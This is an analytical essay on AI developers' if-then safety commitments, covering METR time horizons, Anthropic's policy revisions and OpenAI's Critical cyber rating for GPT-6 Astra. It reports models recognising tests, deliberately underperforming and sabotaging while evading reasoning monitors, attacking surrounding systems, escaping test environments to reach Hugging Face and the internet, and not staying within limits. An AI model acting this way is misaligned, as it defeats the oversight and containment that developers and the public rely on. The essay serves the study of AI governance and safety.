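If a developer sets the trigger at 4.9 hours and the horizon then doubles every 4 months, models will reach 16 hours after about 7 months, and the safeguards will be 5 months late. If it sets the trigger at 0.9 hours and the horizon doubles only every 7 months, the safeguards will be ready about 17 months early.

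Measurement error can also determine whether a developer acts. Suppose a developer in 2025 had adopted the 4.9-hour (293-minute) trigger because METR's figures then showed a 7-month doubling time. In December, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, just under the trigger. METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and the estimate rose to 320 minutes, but the correction in March could have moved it back under the trigger. If the developer had started work on its safeguards in January, they would have been due in January 2027. But by February 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and by November GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks that take a person a working week.

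Doublings of the time horizon are not quite equal steps, but the rule treats them that way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trigger of 3 or 15 minutes would be hard to use, because a slightly better model could jump from there to 30 minutes.

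### A threshold inside the margin of error

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and estimated how close it was. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models' scores on an index of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so this estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report and thought that it apparently had.

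The answer also depends on the period used for comparison, and on whether the threshold covers all of the acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but programmers have misjudged such gains before. Even if individuals do work faster, the company as a whole may not speed up much if everyone is waiting for experiments to finish.

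Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate of 1.9 also includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while relying on the company for access.

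### When a model does less than it could

A threshold is defined by what a model could do, which may be more than it does in a test. Testers therefore have to find the instructions and tools that bring out its full ability, a process they call elicitation. METR first tries its setup on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. An attacker with months to experiment may still find better methods than the testers did.

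A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a model failed a test on purpose, the result would not show that it lacked the ability. METR was partly reassured by how obvious Sol's misbehaviour was, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model behaved much better, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

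Easy tests are good only for identifying models that are unlikely to be dangerous, and poor elicitation and deliberate failure both make them less reliable for this. In the table of invented figures, only 1 per cent of dangerous models failed the quiz, so a fail lowered the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If 10 per cent of dangerous models failed it, for either reason, a fail would lower the probability only to about 5 per cent.

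### Acting before the answer is clear

When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it put the required safeguards in place anyway. This is a good policy if the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, and Anthropic reports that the burden of its protections against chemical and biological weapons was manageable. The policy also means a developer doesn't have to wait for a trial that will be out of date by the time it ends.

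The disadvantage is false alarms. With the invented figures above, if a developer restricts every model that passes the easy quiz, 88 per cent of the models it restricts will be harmless. A filter against dangerous biology may also block students and vaccine researchers. Karnofsky argues that the expected damage safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to useful applications, and he calls this "a high bar".

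Adopting safeguards as a precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to convince governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case. A company may accept the cost of a filter because it can't rule out a danger, but its competitors will want better evidence before they give up sales.

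The same evidence may justify a filter but not a halt. Suppose a model has a 12 per cent chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $2 billion of damage, and either measure would prevent all of it. The expected damage is $240 million, which justifies a $10 million filter but not a $1 billion halt. Someone who puts the probability at 60 per cent expects $1.2 billion of damage, which would justify the halt too, so the parties are again arguing about a probability that nobody knows.

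A developer could add filters as soon as its tests can no longer rule out a capability, and wait for stronger evidence before halting. But if that evidence takes eight months to collect and the time horizon doubles every four months, the newest models will have four times the horizon by then. The developer would therefore need to decide in advance what to do if the result is still ambiguous.

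## What developers did when thresholds were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models that had reached one of their capability thresholds, or that they couldn't show to be below it. Most of these releases are weak evidence of how firm the companies' commitments were, because the safeguards were ready in time and neither company had to delay. The exception is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI realised that Astra might have reached the company's highest capability level for cybersecurity before the safeguards required at that level were in place.

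### Precautionary designations

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included strong filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and security to stop most non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had promised to have both in place before it released a model that reached its weapons threshold. In May it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it activated ASL-3 when it launched the model.

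About a week before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer had to prevent theft of the weights by employees who already had access to systems that handle them. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but outsiders have reason to give a company less credit for keeping its promise when it relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it.

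In June 2025 OpenAI described the protections it was preparing as its models approached "High" in biology, the level at which it requires safeguards before release. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and rated it High (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). The rating was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

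The evidence in biology was still ambiguous more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra exceeded the company's pass marks on three of four tests for the High level, but that two of those three may have become too easy to be useful. On one of those two, Astra answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly, below the pass mark of 80, but its score rose to 90 when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI did this because a model trained to refuse may still know the answer, so the higher score is a cautious upper estimate of what Astra knows. OpenAI kept the High rating but said that laboratory trials might eventually change it.

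In cybersecurity the warning signs were clearer. On a test in which models break into practice systems, OpenAI's score rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI told Axios in December that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that rating, again as a precaution. By July the rating, an exception a year earlier, had become normal for new OpenAI models. OpenAI was treating all three models in its new family, including the two cheaper ones, as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

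Google DeepMind sets an alert level below each threshold as a buffer. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for cyberattacks, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. That August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with weapons, and released it with extra protections while testing continued. This is how a buffer should work, but starting work on safeguards is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a product.

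### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. A model at this level, which is one above High, can attack well-protected systems on its own. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests.

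OpenAI spent the next three weeks collecting more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did far better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unreported flaws.

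The most direct evidence came from laboratory trials on real software. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without suggesting any ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

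Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's own experts had shown success against two. OpenAI could have used these results to justify the lower rating.

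OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the higher rating, because it brought delays and obligations that a company interested only in publicity could have avoided. A Critical rating does also advertise a model's abilities, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in a third area, AI self-improvement. The framework defines High there as the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra solved 78 per cent of a set of real research bugs that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, which was below OpenAI's threshold. An outsider might reasonably disagree with that threshold, but a High rating would have changed little in practice. The only safeguard the framework lists for High in this area is a security standard that OpenAI already had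 to meet because of Astra's other ratings.

OpenAI issued its first Critical rating in cybersecurity only seven months after its first High rating, which was all the warning the lower threshold provided. When it issued the Critical rating, the company was still writing the security requirements for that level.

### What the rule required and what stopped

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but the framework did not set the standard those safeguards had to meet. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. The company therefore had to write the requirements and judge whether it met them within the same few weeks.

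It stopped some of its work during those weeks, but for more than one reason. Much of the work was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The table is based on *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026).

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | From the Hugging Face incident in July until each project met new controls | The incident |
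| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | The incident, and in the August account also Astra's abilities |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August, with a significant number of projects still paused on 18 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Security of the training systems, and more evidence of good behaviour |
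| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still paused on 1 September | The same |

OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued throughout August because it already met the new requirements. Whether this broke the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped everything on 7 August, since the model might have been Critical and the company had no finished standard. On a lenient reading, the rule applied only from the formal designation on 1 September. OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient by then, so on this reading it never had to stop.

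OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). This was a sensible way to reduce the danger, because work inside a secure system is much safer than work outside one. But if the rule lets a company end a halt by writing a specification that it doesn't have to publish, outsiders can't tell whether the company resumed too early.

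The threshold also explains less of the stoppage than the timing implies. *Path to Astra* attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, while the August post cites both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. Only the pause on insecure Astra work clearly followed from the possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That seems fair, but the slowdown would probably have been shorter without the incident.

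### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation. Most customers received a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work, and a small group of testers got access to its full abilities. OpenAI argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to meet the framework's requirements, and it did not invoke its escape clause.

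In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. About one in twelve attempts still succeeded against the model alone, so OpenAI added filters outside the model, stricter limits for suspicious accounts and a monitor that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

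OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

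A more serious weakness is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI answers that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. That may be true, but monitoring was supposed to provide protection if the behavioural tests were wrong.

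The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not specify how much risk may remain, a gap that ailabwatch had criticised. A reader who accepts every figure OpenAI published about Astra may therefore still be unable to tell whether the release met the standard.

### Critical models become ordinary products

In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. Terra has the protections built for Astra and is sold to all paying ChatGPT users and to software developers. Help Net Security reports that it costs a tenth as much per token (roughly, per word) as Astra, and that OpenAI's example of a use for it is reading invoices and entering them into accounting software.

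This is consistent with an if-then commitment, but the same safeguards may be less adequate for a cheaper model, because an attacker can afford more attempts. For illustration, suppose each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the protections. The chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in a hundred. OpenAI can reduce the danger by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. A safeguard standard for Critical models should therefore account for price and scale as well as ability.

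Defenders gain from these abilities too. In November OpenAI gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for finding security flaws and also rated Critical. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as highly severe. Mozilla has begun to fix them. This is a good reason to give such models to people who repair software, which can be done without selling them to everyone.

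| Model and date | Threshold | What the policy required | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out its weapons threshold | ASL-3 safeguards before release | Released it with ASL-3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, 2025 | Google DeepMind's alert levels, below its thresholds | Preparation for the threshold | Tested more and worked on safeguards |
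| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Safeguards before release | Released it with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | A halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards | Paused some of the work, then released it after 27 days |
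| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development and before release | Released it widely with Astra's protections |

### Stopping for other reasons

None of these thresholds kept a model off the market for long. OpenAI stopped more work in 2026 because something had gone wrong, and it held back one model because of that model's behavior in tests. If-then commitments are meant to make a company stop earlier, when a model can do harm but hasn't yet done any.

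The Hugging Face incident happened in July, during a cybersecurity test of AI agents. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring on. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face.

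OpenAI believes that the safeguards it was already using for customers in July would also have prevented the attack, but it was not using them for this test. Its framework required protection against misuse before a High model reached customers, and protection against models acting harmfully on their own for large-scale use inside the company. A test did not fit clearly into either category, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring concentrated on internal use and the main training runs.

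Moving every condition from release to internal use would not completely solve this problem. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for an attacker who had got around them. A dangerous model may therefore be least restricted while its developer is still finding out how dangerous it is. The developer has to decide how securely to run the test beforehand, based on a forecast of the model's abilities, and prepare for a model somewhat more capable than it expects. Axios notes that other leading developers' models, like OpenAI's, have escaped their restrictions during tests.

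On 20 September another OpenAI model reached the live internet, this time during training. The new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account. This pause covered more of OpenAI's work than the one prompted by Astra's possible Critical rating, although the September incident apparently did far less damage than the July one.

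That month OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. A Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from selling Terra in October, so the decision for these two models depended on whether OpenAI trusted the model to stay within its limits.

Stopping after an incident is useful only if the first incident is small enough to learn from, which nobody can count on with a biological weapon. Stopping because of bad behaviour depends on the model not detecting that it is being tested. Thresholds avoid both problems in principle, since a developer can measure an ability before anyone uses it. So far, though, reaching a threshold has mainly led developers to add safeguards, while incidents and bad behaviour have caused the longer delays.

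### Whether the commitments changed conduct

A company that fears lawsuits and bad publicity might build the same safeguards without having promised anything. To show that the commitments mattered, someone has to explain what the company would have done without them, and its employees are best placed to know.

In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its old policy, Karnofsky said he believes that the company's models resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without that policy or a very similar one. He said researchers prioritized the filters that block such requests partly because Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 standard. The filters also needed work from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to run them cheaply, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners that sold access to the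 models had to apply the same rules. A public goal backed by the company's leadership gave all of them a reason to cooperate.

Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's public report on these safeguards made them harder to weaken. When staff want to grant an exemption or change a filter, somebody often points out that the company will have to explain it in the next report. A promise could plausibly affect daily decisions in this way even when nobody outside the company would notice a breach.

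Karnofsky's view of security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy the weights. But he worries that this took attention away from many ordinary improvements. Employees also disagreed about whether the standard was supposed to stop a skilled insider. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard under the easier interpretation without the limits on data, so the policy may have added less than its wording suggested. He isn't sure that even the filters were worth the effort.

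Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, so he is not a neutral source. That makes his criticisms more credible, because they reflect badly on a project he had promoted. His praise calls for more caution, because the new policy relies largely on public goals and much less on the threat of a pause, and his account of the filters supports the view that public goals are enough. He also reports strong pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models had not reached the next thresholds, since finding that they had could have forced the company to stop. He doesn't think this pressure led to unreasonable decisions, but outsiders can't check that.

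OpenAI's conduct provides evidence that doesn't depend on one person's memory. It announced the possible Critical rating within a day, published results that were unfavourable to its own monitoring, and gave most customers a restricted version of Astra. It also took on new monitoring that uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. But OpenAI introduced much of this after the Hugging Face incident, so not all of it can be credited to the framework. The clearest effect of the threshold is that on 7 August, the day it announced the possible Critical rating, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

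It is also unclear how firmly the framework is established at OpenAI. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that specialists in each area report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks. That arrangement could work well, but the framework still leaves the final decision on a release to OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee.

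Outside testers have so far examined the models more than whether companies kept their commitments. Irregular tested what Astra could attack, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, but neither was asked to decide whether OpenAI had followed its halting rule. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes assessments that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four outside organisations, began inside the company in November 2026. The assessments include OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. To find out whether the commitments changed anything, the four organisations would need access to the models and to records of when staff first suspected that a threshold was near, what they proposed to stop, and what the leadership let continue.

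## Whether a developer's own promise holds

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short. It had not yet had to stop, but it expected the next levels of safeguards to be much harder to reach. Governments and central banks have similar trouble with their promises, and economists have studied the problem since the 1970s.

### Promises worth making but not worth keeping

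A promise is time-inconsistent if making it is the best choice today but keeping it will not be the best choice when the time comes. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, it would rather protect the houses than let them flood. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement and build.

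An AI developer can be in the same position. Suppose a developer promises to halt if a dangerous model arrives before its safeguards do, and the promise wins it $1 billion of business from customers who trust it. There is a 20 per cent chance that it will have to halt, which would cost $3 billion, so the expected cost is $600 million and the promise is worth making even for a company that means to keep it. If the dangerous model does arrive, however, the company already has the $1 billion, and halting would cost it $3 billion. If breaking the promise would do only $2 billion of damage to its reputation, it will carry on.

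Customers who can work this out in advance won't pay for the promise. The company would therefore gain if a regulator could fine it $4 billion for a breach, because customers would then believe the promise. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommended making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years.

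### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

The US Federal Reserve had already cut its main interest rate almost to zero by December 2012, and it wanted people to borrow and spend more. That month it said it would keep the rate there at least as long as unemployment, then 7.7 per cent, stayed above 6.5 per cent and it expected inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent. Such a promise is open to time inconsistency. It encourages borrowing because people expect low rates to last into the recovery, but once the recovery comes, a central bank that worries about inflation will want to raise the rate early.

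The Federal Reserve expected unemployment to stay above the threshold until about the middle of 2015. Unemployment fell faster, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and no longer counted as unemployed. In March 2014, with the rate at 6.7 per cent, the Federal Reserve dropped the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information instead. One member of its committee, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the decision, partly because he thought the new wording weakened the credibility of its commitment to its inflation target.

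The Federal Reserve did not give in to the temptation. It had never promised to raise the rate at 6.5 per cent, and it kept the rate near zero until December 2015. It dropped the threshold because unemployment had become a poor guide to whether the economy had recovered. This was a good reason, but a central bank that wanted to break its promise could have given the same one. To be sure the Federal Reserve was keeping its promise, borrowers had to watch interest rates for the next 21 months.

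### Why people keep if-then plans

There is good evidence that individuals act on if-then plans. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 94 tests of whether people achieve a goal more often if they decide in advance when and how they will act, for example "if I have finished breakfast, then I will take my pill". The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, which means the typical person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one.

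These plans work because people often forget what they meant to do or put it off. With a plan, they recognise the right moment and act without deciding again. A developer whose model reaches a threshold has not forgotten its promise, and its directors will certainly decide again whether to keep it, because a halt could cost billions. The moment is also harder to recognise than the end of breakfast, because test results are often ambiguous.

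The evidence may still apply to safeguards a company is willing to fund. Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, needed work from staff with other priorities, which is similar to the problem the experiments studied. But the experiments provide little evidence about the different problem of a halt that the leadership no longer wants.

### How the escape clauses widened

A promise to halt can do harm if careful developers keep it while careless ones go ahead. METR raised this problem when it set out the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and suggested an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace the clause through the first two versions of Anthropic's policy.

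| Text | When the developer may relax its safeguards | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's suggestion, 2023 | Rivals' work poses an unacceptable risk, and the developer has tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, version 1, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments |
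| Anthropic, version 2, 2024 | A rival has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk |

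METR's clause would have been embarrassing to use, because the developer would have had to admit that its own work was dangerous. Anthropic's first clause was narrower still, since it required something close to the end of the world. Its second required only a competitor with weaker safeguards, which is fairly ordinary in an industry with several leading companies. As Williams and Freund point out, the second clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. But it was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was firm.

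### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the revision as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so if one stopped while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

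| | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm, subject to the escape clause | A promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing protections against weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better |
| Security against thieves backed by a state | Required at higher levels, though Anthropic had not defined it in detail | A recommendation for the whole industry |
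| Thresholds for AI research | Two, the lower one for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Only the higher one |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Plans for new safeguards | Broad standards for each future level | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which are not binding |
| Public reporting | Reports when a model or its safeguards called for them | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |

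The Risk Reports are the most useful addition. In each one, Anthropic must estimate the total risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead partly because competitors are just as dangerous, it must say so and compare its safeguards with theirs. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must then approve the report. Anthropic also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its procedures.

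Williams and Freund write that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework" until outside review of the reports themselves becomes compulsory. That happens only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the published report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions.

The revision also reversed the default. Before, Anthropic had to apply strong safeguards unless it could show that a rival lacked them. Now it has to apply the stronger safeguards only if it has evidence of a clear lead, or evidence that all its closest rivals are careful. This matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are. Suppose a competitor has an unreleased model and won't disclose its safeguards. The old policy would still have required strong safeguards, but the new one doesn't require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases, so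 the default will often decide the outcome.

None of the four later versions restored the promise to halt. One April revision added that Anthropic might pause in other situations too, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes as mostly a clarification. Another that month let the Trust request an outside review of any Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. In July Anthropic reduced internal access to the complete report, which it had promised to all staff with regular clearance and now guarantees to at least 200 employees. The rest receive a version with a few passages removed.

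### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky began pressing for the revision in February 2025, and he considers it an improvement rather than a regrettable necessity. He first argues that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements in time. Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection that fast without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

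A goal that nobody expects to reach is also a poor motivator. People had worked urgently on ASL-3 because they could see how to finish it. For the next level, Karnofsky says, teams could either gamble on long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline came late. He compares this to running five kilometres, where someone trying to beat their own best time will run faster than someone trying to break the world record.

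Anthropic supports the claim of impossibility by citing a RAND report, which found that the highest of its five security levels was not currently achievable. But Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level for its most dangerous thresholds, so the finding doesn't show that this recommendation can't be met. Meeting it within two years might still have been unrealistic.

Karnofsky's second argument is that a promise to halt discourages honest assessment. In the invented example, the developer could halt at a cost of $3 billion or break its promise at a cost of $2 billion. It could also conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, which costs almost nothing when the evidence is ambiguous. Nobody has to lie, because each person only has to settle a close question in the company's favour. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic, in judgements about safeguards as well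 as thresholds. Staff have less reason to avoid a frank answer if it no longer forces the company to stop.

His third argument is that a lone halt would not have alarmed anyone. Karnofsky expects the evidence to stay ambiguous for a long time, and thinks that a company that stopped during this period would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He adds that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw, and that a company would soon lose that position if it stopped. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise one.

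Karnofsky also preferred to make the change early. If Anthropic had waited until a model crossed a threshold to use its escape clause, other developers would have learned that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The critics' case

Critics object first to what Anthropic had led people to believe. The company's 2023 announcement said that the policy implicitly required a pause in training if safety work fell behind. One critic recalls employees going further in private, telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

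People also relied on the promise. Some say they made career decisions because of it. Others argue that supporters of an early slowdown by law lost ground because so much talent and money went into tests and company policies instead. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and that politicians were even less willing to support an immediate slowdown. Both replies may be true, but a company that benefits from a false impression for two and a half years has a duty to correct it, whether or not anyone can document their losses.

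The critics' strongest point is that a promise does not constrain its maker if the maker can rewrite it. If Anthropic can remove the condition whenever its leaders think a halt would be a mistake, then the decision to halt always depended on their opinion at the time. Karnofsky answers that the revision took a year of hard work, so the company cannot change the policy whenever it likes. That was a real obstacle, but everyone who had to agree belonged to Anthropic's management or governing bodies, and the people who had relied on the promise had no power to refuse.

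A delay like Kydland and Prescott's two-year one could be a partial remedy. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. It could instead promise that any weakening will take effect six months after publication, except in an emergency. A bad rule would then stay in force for another six months, which is a long time in AI development, but critics, customers and governments could respond before the change freed the company from having to stop.

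Critics also dispute the idea that the world is safer with careful companies in the lead, because a company that matches a reckless rival's pace and safeguards is no longer careful. The people who decided on the change also have a financial interest in it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This is a good reason to want someone else to judge when a company may release itself from a promise, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

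His argument about honesty supports the same conclusion. If a heavy penalty makes staff reluctant to report that a model has crossed a threshold, a company can remove the penalty, as Anthropic did, or let an outsider decide whether the model has crossed it, which keeps the promise intact. Anthropic objects that no well-established organisations exist to review its Risk Reports, and the same would apply to an outside judge of thresholds. Williams and Freund reply that a firm promise to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.

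### The options Anthropic had

Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research organisation GovAI, compare three things that Anthropic could have done.

1. It could have kept the promise and paused when its safeguards were inadequate. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do useful safety research.
2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came. This would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even if it was not.
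3. It could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures.

They prefer the third because they think being honest about constraints is better than leaving a promise in place that nobody will carry out. Their first reaction was negative, and they still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports.

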